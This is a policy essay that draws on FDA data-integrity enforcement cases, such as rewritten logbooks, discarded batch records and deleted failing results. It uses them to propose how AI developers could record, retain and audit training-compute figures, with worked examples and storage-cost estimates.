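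### An exploratory run that became a starting point

Suppose that in February a research team launches run 2026-0093 to try out a new mix of training data. It saves a checkpoint after 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, continues to 2.6 × 10^24 and stops. The register lists the run as exploratory and excludes it from any model's total. In July another team is about to pre-train a new model, Model N. It likes the February checkpoint and starts from that instead of from random values, then spends a further 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer could decide what to count as follows:

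1. Compare the hashes of all the checkpoints that Model N's runs loaded with those from run 2026-0093, including converted copies. If any match, count the compute up to the checkpoint used, whatever the run's label.
2. Check whether Model N trained on unpublished text that the exploratory model wrote. If so, count the computation used to generate it, including rejected text.
3. If neither applies, find out whether run 2026-0093 was a candidate version of Model N that lost to another. If so, mark the exclusion as disputed and give the total both with and without it.
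4. If the run contributed only lessons, exclude it and cite the purpose that the team stated at launch.
5. Record the decision, the evidence and the reviewer's name, and reopen the question if a later job loads one of the run's checkpoints.

Here the first step produces a match. Model N's total is 2.0 × 10^24 + 8.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Without the February run, the developer would have declared 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 15% below the threshold. The Commission's rule excludes the last 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of the exploratory run, although Casper and colleagues would probably count it.

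The February label was correct until July, so nobody necessarily lied. The procedure therefore checks a run's stated purpose late, after the file hashes, and also because purpose is the easiest evidence to rewrite afterwards. The scheduler could detect the change automatically by marking an excluded run for review as soon as another job loads one of its checkpoints. In this case, it would mark the run on the day Model N's training began, when the developer could already work out that the planned total would exceed 10^25 and that it had to notify the Commission.

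A developer could keep the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP out of the total by training Model N to imitate the exploratory model's answers instead of loading its checkpoint. The Commission excludes the training of parent models in distillation, so only the computation used to generate the answers would count. Casper and colleagues give a real example of a similar exclusion. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Better records can't fix this gap in the counting rule, but a register would show a regulator how much computation the exclusion removed.

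### Who could hold up a release

Some AI developers already have internal reviews before release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations that leadership can accept or reject. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. Both arrangements concern risk management, and neither was designed to check compute records line by line.

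An advisory group would also be weaker than a quality unit, which has the authority to reject a batch. A compute reviewer would need at least the power to hold a release until the file was complete. Companies should find this easier to accept than the rejection of a drug batch, because a batch that fails its specification can't be sold as it is, whereas a model with a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can still go on the market once the provider meets the extra duties. The power to hold a release matters most for models with downloadable parameters, since a developer can't recall downloaded copies as Barr had to recall its tablets.

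The infrastructure team understands the logs best, but it is a poor choice of reviewer for the same reason it should not control them. The safety team has the technical skill, though its members may have helped train the model. Internal audit is more independent and often reports to the board, but its staff may never have read a training log. Barr had a similar problem when it gave final sign-off on failure investigations to an employee with no scientific training. Wolin wrote that he had little confidence in the decision.

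The best arrangement is probably a small group within internal audit that includes a few engineers experienced in large training runs. The group would report to the board, and its members' pay and promotion would not depend on launch dates. It would need its own access to the scheduler's records, because a reviewer who sees only a summary from the training team can't find a run that the team left out. None of this would stop a board that wanted a false total, but an outside auditor could later compare the group's notes with the raw logs.

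A signature would not be enough to show that the group had reviewed the records. Burgess and colleagues report that FDA warning letters since 2014 have cited batch records signed by people who had not reviewed them. The system could log which files the reviewer opened and for how long, which would at least reveal when someone had approved a 400-page file in two minutes.

The group should also receive reports from staff. FDA requires drug makers to investigate tips about falsified records fully and formally within their quality system, whoever reported them and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An engineer who notices that Model N started from an "exploratory" checkpoint should likewise be able to tell the group directly, without having to accuse a colleague of fraud.

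### The burden on research

Researchers could reasonably object that most experiments fail, and that people who must justify each one will try fewer. They may also start writing the stated purpose of each run to please the reviewer. A list of everything a laboratory tried and abandoned would also be valuable to competitors, so keeping it in one place is risky.

The drug rules don't cover all research. According to FDA, data become a CGMP record when someone generates them to satisfy a CGMP requirement. Inspectors also routinely ask for other relevant records, such as shipping papers that help them reconstruct what happened. An AI developer can't decide at the time of an experiment whether the rules should cover its data, because an experiment run in February may become part of a product in July.

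Explaining small jobs in groups, as suggested earlier, would reduce the burden. The scheduler could automatically record which checkpoints each job read and wrote. Only large jobs, and those whose checkpoints somebody reused, would need their own explanation and a review. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 jobs a week and 1% of them exceed 1,000 GPU-hours. Explaining those 50 large jobs, at ten minutes each, would take a little over eight hours a week across the company.

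The real burden depends on how many jobs are large, and at a frontier developer the share could be much higher than 1%. But a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier, and a team that gets that much computing time has presumably already had to justify the request. Secrecy is a harder problem. The developer could keep the register in-house and lodge only its fingerprints outside, but reviewers would still have to see the failed experiments, and some reviewers will eventually leave to work for a rival.

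## Keeping logs and checkpoints

A reviewer can trace Model N back to the February run only if the developer still has that run's hashes in July, and an auditor may need to trace it five years later. Engineering teams routinely delete old logs and checkpoints to free disk space, so they can destroy evidence without meaning to hide anything. The drug rules specify what records manufacturers must keep, in what form and for how long.

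### Originals, true copies and backups

eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements* allows drug makers to keep either original records or true copies, such as photocopies or microfilm. FDA also accepts electronic copies if they preserve the original's content and meaning, including its metadata, which is the context needed to understand a value. FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Similarly, a training log exported to a spreadsheet would not be a true copy if it lost the column of job numbers, because nobody could tell which run the figures describe.

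eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* requires backup data to be exact, complete and secure from alteration, accidental erasure or loss. FDA takes "backup" to mean a true copy that the firm keeps securely for the whole retention period. A temporary copy made in case the computer crashes does not qualify.

By that standard, many checkpoints are not backups, because their main purpose is to let a run resume after a crash. Engineers often set the software to keep only the latest few. Run 2026-0417 saved a checkpoint every two hours, so if the software kept three at a time, it would delete each one six hours after saving it. To serve as records, checkpoints would have to go to storage where the training team can't delete them.

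FDA also expects a backup to be in the original format or a compatible one. That could be difficult for checkpoints, since training software often splits them across many machines and a later version of the software may not be able to load them. The developer would also need to keep the program that loads them and have access to suitable hardware. Just holding a 1.4 TB checkpoint in memory takes 18 chips with 80 GB each.

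The backup rule makes an exception for some calculated data. If a computer has taken over a laboratory's calculations, the firm may keep a written record of the program and its validation data instead of a backup. A developer could similarly discard hourly averages that it can recalculate from the raw log, if it keeps the script and evidence that the script works.

### The infrared spectrum and the loss curve

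FDA calls a record static if its data are fixed, like a sheet of paper or an image, and dynamic if the user can interact with its content. Its main example is an infrared spectrometer, which measures how much infrared light a sample absorbs at each frequency. Different substances absorb at different frequencies, so the spectrum helps to identify what is in the sample. An analyst can reprocess the spectral file but not a printout, and the printout may leave out the part of the spectrum that shows signs of a contaminant. The laboratory therefore has to keep the file. But if a balance produces only a paper slip, the slip is the original record.

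A saved image of a loss curve has much the same weakness. The curve plots the model's prediction error, or loss, against the number of training updates. A model with random starting values and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token nearly equal probability, so its loss starts near ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. A model that starts from a trained checkpoint might begin near 2. If the image leaves out the first few thousand updates, a reader could easily miss that the run built on computation from an earlier one.

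Images also lose detail. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers 940 of the run's 940,000 updates, or about 45 minutes of training. Because the horizontal axis is in updates, the plot doesn't show how many chips were working or for how long.

The comparison is imperfect because even a complete loss curve doesn't measure compute, and a plain text log is close to a static record, since printing it would lose little except the ability to search it. The spreadsheet that calculates the compute total is a better match because FDA's description of dynamic records includes spreadsheets with formulas that a user can change. A PDF of the developer's calculation might show 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the generator in the invented lineage, while the spreadsheet would also show that the formula counted only the synthetic tokens the developer kept.

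### Reserve samples

Drug makers also keep some of the product. Under § 211.170 (eCFR, Part 211), the manufacturer sets aside a reserve sample of every batch and of every lot in each shipment of active ingredient. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests, except those for sterility and fever-causing contaminants. The manufacturer stores the drug samples in the packaging used for sale, or an equivalent, and examines samples from representative batches once a year for deterioration. If a patient complains two years later, the laboratory can test samples from the same batch.

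A retained checkpoint is easier to look after than a retained drug sample in some ways. Testing doesn't use it up, so a second copy is needed only in case the first is lost. For the yearly examination, the developer could recalculate the file's hash, which would reveal any damage.

Years after training, an auditor could use the checkpoint to count the model's parameters exactly, measure its abilities with new tests, and compare it with a later model that may descend from it. The optimiser state often includes a count of updates as well. For run 2026-0417, with 16 million tokens per update, that count would give

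940,000 × 1.6 × 10^7 × 6 × 10^11 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

This check is useful but weak proof, because engineers may reset the count when they start a new training stage, and anyone who can edit the file can change it. The check also requires the number of tokens per update, which has to come from the configuration.

An auditor can't test a checkpoint to find out how many GPU-hours the developer used, the way a laboratory can retest a tablet to measure its dose. The checkpoint also can't show how many synthetic tokens the developer rejected or which branches it abandoned.

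An auditor could test some of the model's history by rerunning part of the training from a saved checkpoint. The developer would also need to keep the code, the order in which the model saw the data, and the random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random-number generators). The seeds and code take up little space, but at 4 bytes per token, the training data for run 2026-0417 would take up to 60 TB, as much as 43 full checkpoints.

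FDA has a separate sampling rule for studies that compare how the body absorbs different versions of a drug. According to FDA's *Retention Samples*, the retained samples let the agency obtain the product that subjects received, and their absence from the testing facility is one of the most common inspection findings. Outside evaluators of AI models could do something similar without storing any parameters, by recording the hash of the model they tested. The developer then couldn't later present a different checkpoint as the tested one.

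### How long to keep them

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping earlier versions of a model's documentation until 10 years after they place the model on the market. The Code's safety and security chapter sets the same minimum for the technical documentation it requires. Retention periods for drug records differ in both length and when they start.

| Material | Minimum term | Starting point |
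|---|---|---|
| Drug batch record | 1 year | The batch's expiry date |
| Batch record for certain over-the-counter drugs without an expiry date | 3 years | Distribution of the batch |
| Reserve sample of an active ingredient, in most drugs | 1 year | Expiry of the last lot of the drug that contains it |
| Earlier versions of EU model documentation | 10 years | The model's placement on the market |
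| EU records of serious incidents | 5 years | The incident or the document, whichever is later |

A tablet with a three-year shelf life therefore needs records for about four years. Ten years is longer, but the period runs out even if people are still using the model. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have started the ten years when the model was withdrawn from the market, which is closer to the drug rule. The final version gives developers a fixed date and matches the ten years that Article 18 of the AI Act sets for documentation on high-risk AI systems.

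Neither chapter of the Code appears to require developers to keep raw training logs or intermediate checkpoints for those ten years. A developer could keep a form that states its compute total and delete the evidence behind that figure.

A ten-year retention period may also be too short when a developer builds one model on another. If a developer releases a model in 2027 and builds a second on its parameters in 2035, the retention period for the first model's documentation may end in 2037, only two years after the second model's release. Under the drug rule for active ingredients, how long a manufacturer must keep a reserve sample depends on the last product that contains the ingredient. A developer could likewise keep a training run's records until ten years after the release of the last model that descends from it.

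### What storage would cost

The 14 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint typically consist of 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit format, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages that the optimiser uses. Keeping only the 16-bit parameters would shrink the checkpoint from 1.4 TB to 0.2 TB, but nobody could resume training exactly where it stopped.

Storage prices vary by provider and contract, so the table uses illustrative prices of $20 per terabyte per month for storage that returns files immediately and $1 for an archive that may take hours. It covers one copy kept for ten years and excludes retrieval charges.

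| What the developer keeps from the 760-hour run | Size | Ready storage | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint every hour (760) | 1.06 PB | $2.6 million | $128,000 |
| A full checkpoint every two hours (380) | 532 TB | $1.3 million | $64,000 |
| A full checkpoint every day (32) | 45 TB | $108,000 | $5,400 |
| Only the hashes of 760 checkpoints | 49 KB | Under $1 | Under $1 |

The run costs $15.2 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Keeping hourly checkpoints in ready storage would add about a sixth to that, and keeping daily ones would add less than 1%. A backup in another location doubles the storage cost. Mixture-of-experts models are more expensive to store relative to their compute, because a checkpoint contains all the parameters, not just the active ones.

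Hashes are almost free, but they can only confirm the identity of a file that somebody still has. A sensible compromise would be to keep the hashes of all checkpoints and full copies of some:

- The developer keeps every hash, log and configuration file for the full term, since they take up little space.
- It keeps all 380 full checkpoints for 90 days after the run, so that reviewers can ask for any of them. In ready storage this costs about $32,000.
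- It then keeps two consecutive checkpoints from each day, 64 in total, so that an auditor could rerun two hours of training instead of a whole day.
- It keeps the final checkpoint, and any that another job loaded, until the term of the last descendant ends.
- It keeps all the synthetic text in the lineage, including the rejected three-quarters. At 4 bytes per token this takes 16 TB.

If no other job loaded an intermediate checkpoint, the long-term copies take up about 107 TB. Keeping them for ten years would cost $257,000 in readily accessible storage or $13,000 in an archive. The rejected text seems especially worth keeping, since it takes up only 12 TB and is direct evidence of computation that a developer might otherwise leave out of the total.

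The developer should not choose the 64 checkpoints itself, because it could avoid embarrassing parts of the run. A public random number could determine the selection, provided it is published after the developer has given all the hashes to an outside party.

The archive might be too slow to satisfy a strict reading of the drug rules. Section 211.180(c) lets a firm keep records elsewhere if it can retrieve them immediately by computer. A day's delay seems harmless for a five-year-old checkpoint, but an auditor needs the logs straight away to decide which checkpoints to request.

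### Retained weights as a target for thieves

Theft is probably a stronger objection to keeping checkpoints than the cost of storage, which is low. A stolen batch record may help a competitor, but the thief still needs a factory to make the drug, whereas a stolen checkpoint is already a working model. A checkpoint from before safety training may also answer dangerous requests that the released model refuses, and the optimiser state makes it easier to continue training.

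Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories protect a model's parameters until they publish them for download or securely delete them. Keeping a checkpoint therefore prolongs the security duty, and deleting it is an easy way to end that duty. The chapter also exempts a model once at least one publicly downloadable model is more capable, which could well happen to a frontier checkpoint before its ten-year retention period ends.

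The chapter also calls for an internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased parameters, and for encryption of stored copies as appropriate. The registry could also serve as the inventory of checkpoints that a compute auditor needs. But encryption creates a new way to lose a record. If a developer destroys the key, the checkpoint becomes unreadable, even though the file and its hash remain. To guard against this, an outside custodian could hold a spare key but no copy of the file.

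A developer can't reasonably solve the security problem by refusing all access. FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports* explains that a drug maker can't demonstrate compliance with records that are closed to FDA. By the same principle, an AI developer couldn't justify an exclusion with a checkpoint that no auditor may examine. The drug rules also let inspectors copy records, but that right probably shouldn't extend to parameters. An auditor could test the checkpoint on the developer's premises and leave with only the results.

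### When the developer must delete data

Other duties may require a developer to delete data it must keep under a retention rule. A publisher's licence may require the developer to delete the publisher's articles when the contract ends, and EU data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. That right has exceptions, including one for data that a company must process to meet a legal obligation, so a binding retention rule would give developers firmer grounds for keeping records than a voluntary code.

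A developer can often delete training data and still keep an accurate compute count, because the count depends on the number of tokens and not their content. Suppose the developer has to remove 10^9 tokens of forum posts from the data for run 2026-0417. It can delete the text and keep the token count, the old and new hashes of the file, and the date and reason for the deletion. The run's compute total still includes the 6 × 10^20 FLOP spent training on those posts, which is less than a hundredth of a percent of the run. An auditor could no longer exactly rerun any segment that used the posts, so the record should identify the affected segments.

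Deleting a checkpoint is more serious. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a court or regulator might decide that the parameters must be deleted. Before deletion, a reviewer from outside the training team should record the parameter count, the number of updates and any later jobs that loaded the checkpoint. The reviewer should also confirm that the duty to delete covers the checkpoint, because a developer could otherwise use one person's erasure request as an excuse to destroy evidence about a whole run.

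## How drug records were falsified and how it came to light

Drug inspectors have often seen firms destroy or replace evidence, usually paper records. Most public accounts of these cases come from FDA warning letters. FDA may send and publish a letter when an inspection finds serious violations and the firm's reply doesn't satisfy the agency. The letter is FDA's own account, which no court has tested. FDA also removes trade secrets before publication, so readers may not learn which product or machine was involved, or even what the operator claimed to have done.

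In its letters, FDA called one firm's equipment logbook "fraudulent", which is a finding that somebody meant to deceive. It used the word "discrepancies" for another firm's batch entries that did not match what the machine was doing, which is not a finding of intent.

### Apollo's batch records and the machine's own data

In August 2019 an FDA investigator spent five days at Apollo Health and Beauty Care in North York, Ontario. Apollo made over-the-counter medicines, some of them for children, for other companies. The investigator was reading Apollo's inquiry into a bulk lot that had failed a test of how much of a certain substance it contained. According to FDA's *Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc* (2019), the investigator found several mismatches between what operators had entered in batch records and the data in the human-machine interface, the control panel operators use to run a production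 machine.

In FDA's one example, an operator had recorded carrying out a numbered step on the batch, but the panel's data indicated that the equipment was not operating at that time. The published letter doesn't show whether the step was mixing, heating or something else. Apollo's quality unit then acknowledged that operators did not treat the product as the batch record indicated, which suggests that they did this regularly. A skipped step might also explain why the lot failed its test, although FDA did not draw that connection.

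Apollo promised to select batch records at random, compare them with the panel's data and investigate any mismatch. FDA found this inadequate because Apollo had not committed to finding out how many records were wrong and had not established why operators wrote down steps they hadn't performed. The company had not looked for similar problems elsewhere in the plant or assessed the medicines already on sale. FDA also wanted to know why managers and the quality unit had missed all this.

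The same letter describes another weak explanation. A different lot had tested low, and Apollo blamed leftover rinse water for diluting the first units off the filling line. It released everything filled after 13:45. The explanation may have been correct, but Apollo could not show the investigator any manufacturing inquiry that confirmed it.

FDA stopped Apollo's products at the US border with an import alert on 16 December 2019 and sent the letter a week later. In it, FDA cited the mismatched entries under the rule on calibrating and checking automatic equipment, but did not accuse anyone of lying. Pink Sheet's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*, however, treated the entries as lies and the case as a sign that FDA was extending a laboratory technique to the production floor. Pink Sheet explained that investigators had for some years compared laboratories'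 written records with the data stored in their instruments. Redica Systems, which tracks inspections, pointed out that Apollo was not the first plant where investigators had compared such panel data with paper batch records.

Both sets of data belonged to Apollo, so its quality unit could have made the same comparison at any time, without special equipment or an informant. The panel's data were useful because they came from the machine as it ran, while the operators wrote their entries separately.

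Training clusters also hold overlapping records of this kind. The reconciliation for run 2026-0417 attributed 0.33 million GPU-hours to evaluations, which is 33 hours on all 10,000 chips. An evaluation doesn't change the model, so if the storage system logged a new 1.4 TB checkpoint with optimiser state every two hours during that period, the chips were almost certainly training something. But the parallel with drug records holds only if the team that writes the run record can't also edit the storage log to match it.

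Apollo's proposed check would also work badly for training compute. It starts from the batch record, which makes sense when the fear is that operators claim work they didn't do. But if a developer leaves out a run, there is no record to select, so reviewers would have to start from the machine data and look for each job's run record.

### Invented and substituted data

Some firms have falsified whole documents. European Pharmaceutical Review's *OTC drug manufacturer receives warning letter for data integrity issues* reports that Ningbo Huize gave FDA investigators several falsified documents, including batch records for multiple drugs and reports that purported to show its equipment was properly cleaned. At Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan, the chief quality officer admitted to supplying false manufacturing records, including falsified data in a logbook, according to RAPS's *FDA cites drug manufacturers,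 compounders over sterility issues*. That officer was responsible for catching false records, so a quality unit is reliable only to the extent that it is independent of anyone who wants records falsified.

Invented records are hard to keep consistent with one another. FDA noticed that batch records and equipment logbooks at Global Calcium, an Indian supplier of active ingredients, showed two different ingredients on the same equipment at the same time. RAPS's *FDA warns Indian API supplier* reports that the firm failed to explain how this was possible. An auditor of training records could look for similar impossibilities, such as one chip recorded as fully used by two jobs at once. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply only 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so records showing 260,000 for one day must be mistaken or falsified. This test can detect invented work, but it would miss a hidden training run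 because leaving out a run lowers the daily total.

Substitution means presenting real data from one product as data from another. The American generic-drug scandal of 1989 revealed that some firms had tested the brand-name medicine and submitted the results as those of their own copy. A developer could similarly present the complete and accurate log of a smaller, related model as that of the model it released. The log would pass every internal check. The defence is to compare the hash of the last checkpoint in the log with the hash of the released file, and to account for any conversion in between.

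### Logbooks and batch records rewritten

The closest case to hidden training compute is probably Dabur India, whose Silvassa plant FDA inspected from 12 to 16 January 2026. The investigator asked for the usage logbook of a production line that management described as dedicated to one product. Dabur took several days to hand over a logbook, which looked new. The investigator later found the original in the document room. According to FDA's *Dabur India Limited* (2026), the original listed multiple over-the-counter medicines for the US market that the newer version left out.

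According to the list of observations that FDA (2026) issued at the end of the inspection, Dabur falsified the log on 15 January, the fourth day of the visit, to conceal that it made several products on the equipment. The false log covered April 2024 to December 2025. Residues of one medicine can contaminate the next, so a manufacturer with shared equipment has to show that its cleaning removes them. FDA found Dabur's evidence on cleaning inadequate, and a logbook with only one product in it would presumably have made that evidence seem unnecessary.

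Dabur attributed the false logbook to "inadequate documentation controls, insufficient oversight, and lack of robust governance", although someone had forged it. FDA objected that the firm was treating its data problems as isolated gaps in procedure. On 13 May FDA recommended that Dabur consider a recall. Dabur recalled some products on 2 June, and FDA issued an import alert on 5 June and a warning letter on 24 July.

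A developer could do the same with an export from its scheduler. It could tell a regulator that Cluster A was used only for Model M, and supply a log with the Model N jobs removed. The remaining entries would all be genuine. A reviewer who had only that export might notice idle chips, but could not tell which jobs were missing. At Dabur, the investigator could compare the two versions because the firm hadn't destroyed the first. Detection would depend less on luck if the developer lodged a fingerprint of the log every month. If it then rewrote 21 months of entries in a day, the new log would stop matching the fingerprints at the first altered month.

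The quality unit at Chemspec Chemicals, an Indian maker of active ingredients, kept two separate logbooks for issuing lot numbers, which together showed that it had issued two batch records for the same lots. During the inspection in July and August 2025, investigators saw two batch records in use on the production floor without control numbers or any sign that the quality unit had issued them. FDA's *Chemspec Chemicals Private Limited* (2025) reports that the firm had replaced many pages of completed batch records and thrown the originals away. It had made and released some lots without a batch record.

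Investigators also watched production staff in an office fill in weights, solvents and temperatures for earlier operations that they had neither performed nor witnessed. The figures might have been right, since someone could have passed them on, but nobody reading the finished record could have known that the staff who filled it in had not been there.

Chemspec said it had wrongly classed the page replacements as administrative corrections, so its procedures had not required an investigation. It blamed the undocumented releases on a shortage of quality staff. It recovered about half of the original batch records. FDA did not accuse it of fraud, but noted that an earlier letter, from February 2025, had described similar faults.

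The "administrative correction" is worth guarding against in training records too. If an engineer changes the generator's entry from 562,000 to 140,000 GPU-hours, the effect on the total is the same whether or not she calls it a typing error. A sensible rule would require an investigation whenever a change affects a number used to calculate training compute, however the change is labeled. Spelling corrections to a dataset's name could go through without one.

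Unexo Lifesciences, an Indian manufacturer, both rewrote batch records and threw records away. ECA Academy's *Discarded Batch Documentation again found during Inspection* describes torn batch records in plastic bags on the firm's roof. Some were records that the firm had allegedly been unable to find. Others were incomplete duplicates, with the same batch numbers and issue dates as the records it had shown the inspectors. Because the firm had prepared batch records after the event to present to inspectors, its numbering was perfectly consistent, and FDA questioned whether the reconciled records were valid.

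### Paper in bags and a binder in a drum

Staff at Tentamus India, a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad, tried to remove two large garbage bags as an inspection began on 14 August 2025. The bags contained torn analytical records, including chromatography results and spreadsheets with handwritten notes. Some of the records came from a study meant to prove that a method for measuring impurities worked. The study's official file contained only handwritten values, and the original data were in the bags, according to FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026).

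Laboratory staff also kept personal diaries of procedures, results and changes to methods, and the firm had no system for controlling or retaining them. Software teams often keep similar informal records. The true reason engineers restarted a training run or changed its utilisation figure may be in a private spreadsheet or a chat thread that is deleted after 90 days. A compute auditor who asks only for the formal record could easily miss it.

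On the first day of the inspection, the laboratory manager signed records in front of the investigator and dated them 6 March, more than five months earlier. Investigators also found five blank maintenance forms already signed as completed and dated 9 January 2025. The firm suspended the supervisor it said had been backdating documents, but FDA noted that several earlier inspections had found the same kind of fault.

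In another case, Tentamus tested a sample for microbes on 31 August 2023 and reported on 11 September that there were too many to count. It issued revised reports on 30 September and 3 November with passing results for the same sample and test date, but had no investigation or other document to justify the change. Tentamus replied that its customer had told it not to investigate because the testing was "for informational purposes only". FDA rejected this because an agreement with a client does not override a laboratory's legal duties.

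That reply resembles a developer's claim that a large run was only "exploratory", because in both cases the work's label is used as the reason not to examine it.

Tentamus first denied using certain internal audit forms, then said it had last used them a year before the inspection. Investigators found eight in a stack of papers in the microbiology manager's office. An unofficial form recorded problems from 7 July 2025, about six weeks before the inspection, including microbiological plates that a logbook listed as incubating but that could not be found. The manager told FDA that senior management had instructed him not to share details of the audits. By law, delaying or limiting an inspection can itself make a drug adulterated, and FDA applied that provision to the products Tentamus had tested.

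At a plant in Puducherry, India, run by the manufacturer Strides, an investigator found a blue binder of batch records for US-bound drugs in a 55-gallon drum in the scrap yard, according to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Strides On Data Integrity*. Some documents in the drum dated from a week before the inspection. FDA warned the firm about uncontrolled destruction of records. Throwing a record away does not prove that its contents were damaging, and some of this may have been untidiness, but the firm can't prove that once the records are gone.

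An engineer can delete a directory of training logs in a second, leaving no torn paper for an inspector to find. But copies tend to accumulate in backups and on other people's machines. The closest equivalent to a garbage bag of discarded records would be a storage snapshot from the night before the deletion, which an auditor would have to request before it expired.

### Failing results deleted or reworked

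Firms can also keep nearly complete records and leave out only the failing results. Fareva Amboise, a French manufacturer of human and veterinary medicines, filled sterile vials in a zone where the air must contain very few particles, and counters there measured the particles and stored the readings. In September 2025, FDA investigators found several stored readings above the limit for the cleanest zone. The firm searched extensively but could not produce the original printouts. Staff had repeated the measurements and put only the passing ones into the batch records, according to FDA's *Fareva Amboise* (2026).

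The counters did not require users to log in, and operators could change the date and the alarm limits. Fareva promised to retrain staff and bought new counters that would send their data to a server. FDA thought retraining was a poor immediate remedy for "what appears to be data suppression" and complained that the firm had not committed to assessing batches it had already released.

At Fareva, investigators also compared the records with what they saw themselves. On 8 September they watched operators intervene in the filling line, which can let in contamination. They saw significantly more interventions than the firm had recorded in its practice runs, which are supposed to simulate the worst conditions of real production. For another batch, numerous interventions were missing from the batch record. Fareva proposed checking future intervention records against video. A compute regulator might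 similarly watch one day of a long training run and check whether that day's entries mention every restart and every change of settings.

The Czech manufacturer Interpharm Praha had a working audit trail, and it was full of changes. FDA examined 8,906 entries from its chromatography software in October 2015. FDA's *Interpharm Praha A.S* (2016) gives the counts, each of them a minimum:

| Type of entry | Number | Share of all entries |
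|---|---|---|
| Deleted results | 1,441 | 16% |
| Manual integration | 3,643 | 41% |
| Altered sample sets | 194 | 2% |
| **Total** | **5,278** | **59%** |

Manual integration means redrawing a peak's limits by hand. Analysts sometimes do this for honest reasons, so the figure of 3,643 is not a count of frauds. FDA nevertheless classed all three types as deletion or manipulation, and BioPharma Dive described its letter as more explicit than usual. Analysts could delete failing, odd and even satisfactory results without authorisation, and staff confirmed that such changes were common. Some peaks that might have been impurities were missing from the data the quality unit used to decide whether to release a batch.

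The Interpharm case shows that an audit trail has little value if no one reads it. The software had recorded more than five thousand changes, and the firm had no procedure limiting what users could do. So many edits also make the serious ones hard to spot, because a reviewer can't think hard about 3,643 redrawn peaks, and the few that turned a failure into a pass look like all the others.

The compute record would need some way to sort versions of a calculation. If a developer's calculation has 300 versions, most will have changed the total only trivially. The reviewer should start with those that lowered it, especially any that took it from above 10^25 FLOP to below. In the invented lineage, changing the utilisation figure alone from 40% to 37.5% was enough to do this.

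### Documents written by AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, had a newer kind of bad record. The firm made homeopathic products, including some it claimed would relieve shingles and genital herpes, and its owner had used AI agents to write the drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) cites the firm for failing to review what the agents produced. When investigators told Purolea that it had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires, the firm replied that its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Purolea has since stopped production.

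FDA's warning letter to Purolea was the first to cite a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its CGMP duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). That citation was not for falsification. The attorney Kalie Richardson, quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), thought that FDA objected to the lack of review and not to drafting documents with AI. The letter supports her reading, because in it FDA told Purolea that if the company resumed work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output.

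AI developers are likely to use their own models to draft run plans and calculate compute, so they could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If an agent left rejected synthetic text out of the total, probably with a fluent explanation of its figure, and an engineer accepted the arithmetic without checking, the reported figure would be too low even though neither was trying to deceive anyone.

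### How the false records came to light

The firms above falsified or mishandled records in many ways, but investigators discovered this through relatively few routes. For each route, the table adds a counterpart in AI training, extrapolated from the drug cases, and a way the route could fail.

| Route of discovery | Drug example | Training-record counterpart | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
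| Insider | The quality chief at Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan admits to false records | An engineer reports a run booked to another project | Few people know, or they fear for their jobs |
| Machine log | Apollo's control panel; Fareva's particle counters | The storage system logs new checkpoints during hours booked as evaluations | The same team can edit both records |
| Discarded paper | Bags at Tentamus and Unexo; the drum at Strides | A backup still contains a log that somebody deleted | The backup expires before anyone asks |
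| Duplicate record | Dabur's two logbooks; Chemspec's two batch records for one lot | Two exports of the same month's scheduler log differ | The developer destroys the first version |
| Missing object | Plates at Dabur that should have been in the incubators | The register lists a checkpoint that storage doesn't hold | Routine deletion looks identical |
| Impossible timing | Global Calcium's two ingredients on one machine | One chip does two full-time jobs in the same hour | A hidden run creates no overlap |
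| Statistical anomaly | No failed microbiological tests at Dabur for five years | A large cluster reports months of work without a crash | The falsifier adds some plausible failures |

In the best-known insider case, a former executive of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, reported the company's false data to the US authorities. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. Unlike a comparison of logs, an insider can describe intentions and point to records that an inspector wouldn't know to request. FDA now asks firms like Dabur and Tentamus whether they will appoint a chief integrity officer with full authority to receive anonymous complaints. Insider reports may be the most valuable way to detect false compute records, since several engineers would know about a large training run.

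At Dabur, notebooks listed microbiological plates as incubating, but the plates were not in the incubators. According to FDA, the firm said an untrained microbiologist had thrown them out by accident. An auditor could similarly check AI training records against the objects they describe by picking checkpoints from the register and asking the developer to load them. This test only covers what the register lists, so it is better at finding false entries than missing ones.

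Statistical checks need more care. According to Medical Dialogues' *Bird Droppings, Missing Test Data, Fraudulent Records*, Dabur's quality unit failed to notice that the plant had gone five years without an out-of-specification microbiological result. How suspicious that is depends on the number of tests and the normal failure rate. If one test in 200 would ordinarily fail, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent tests is

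0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%.

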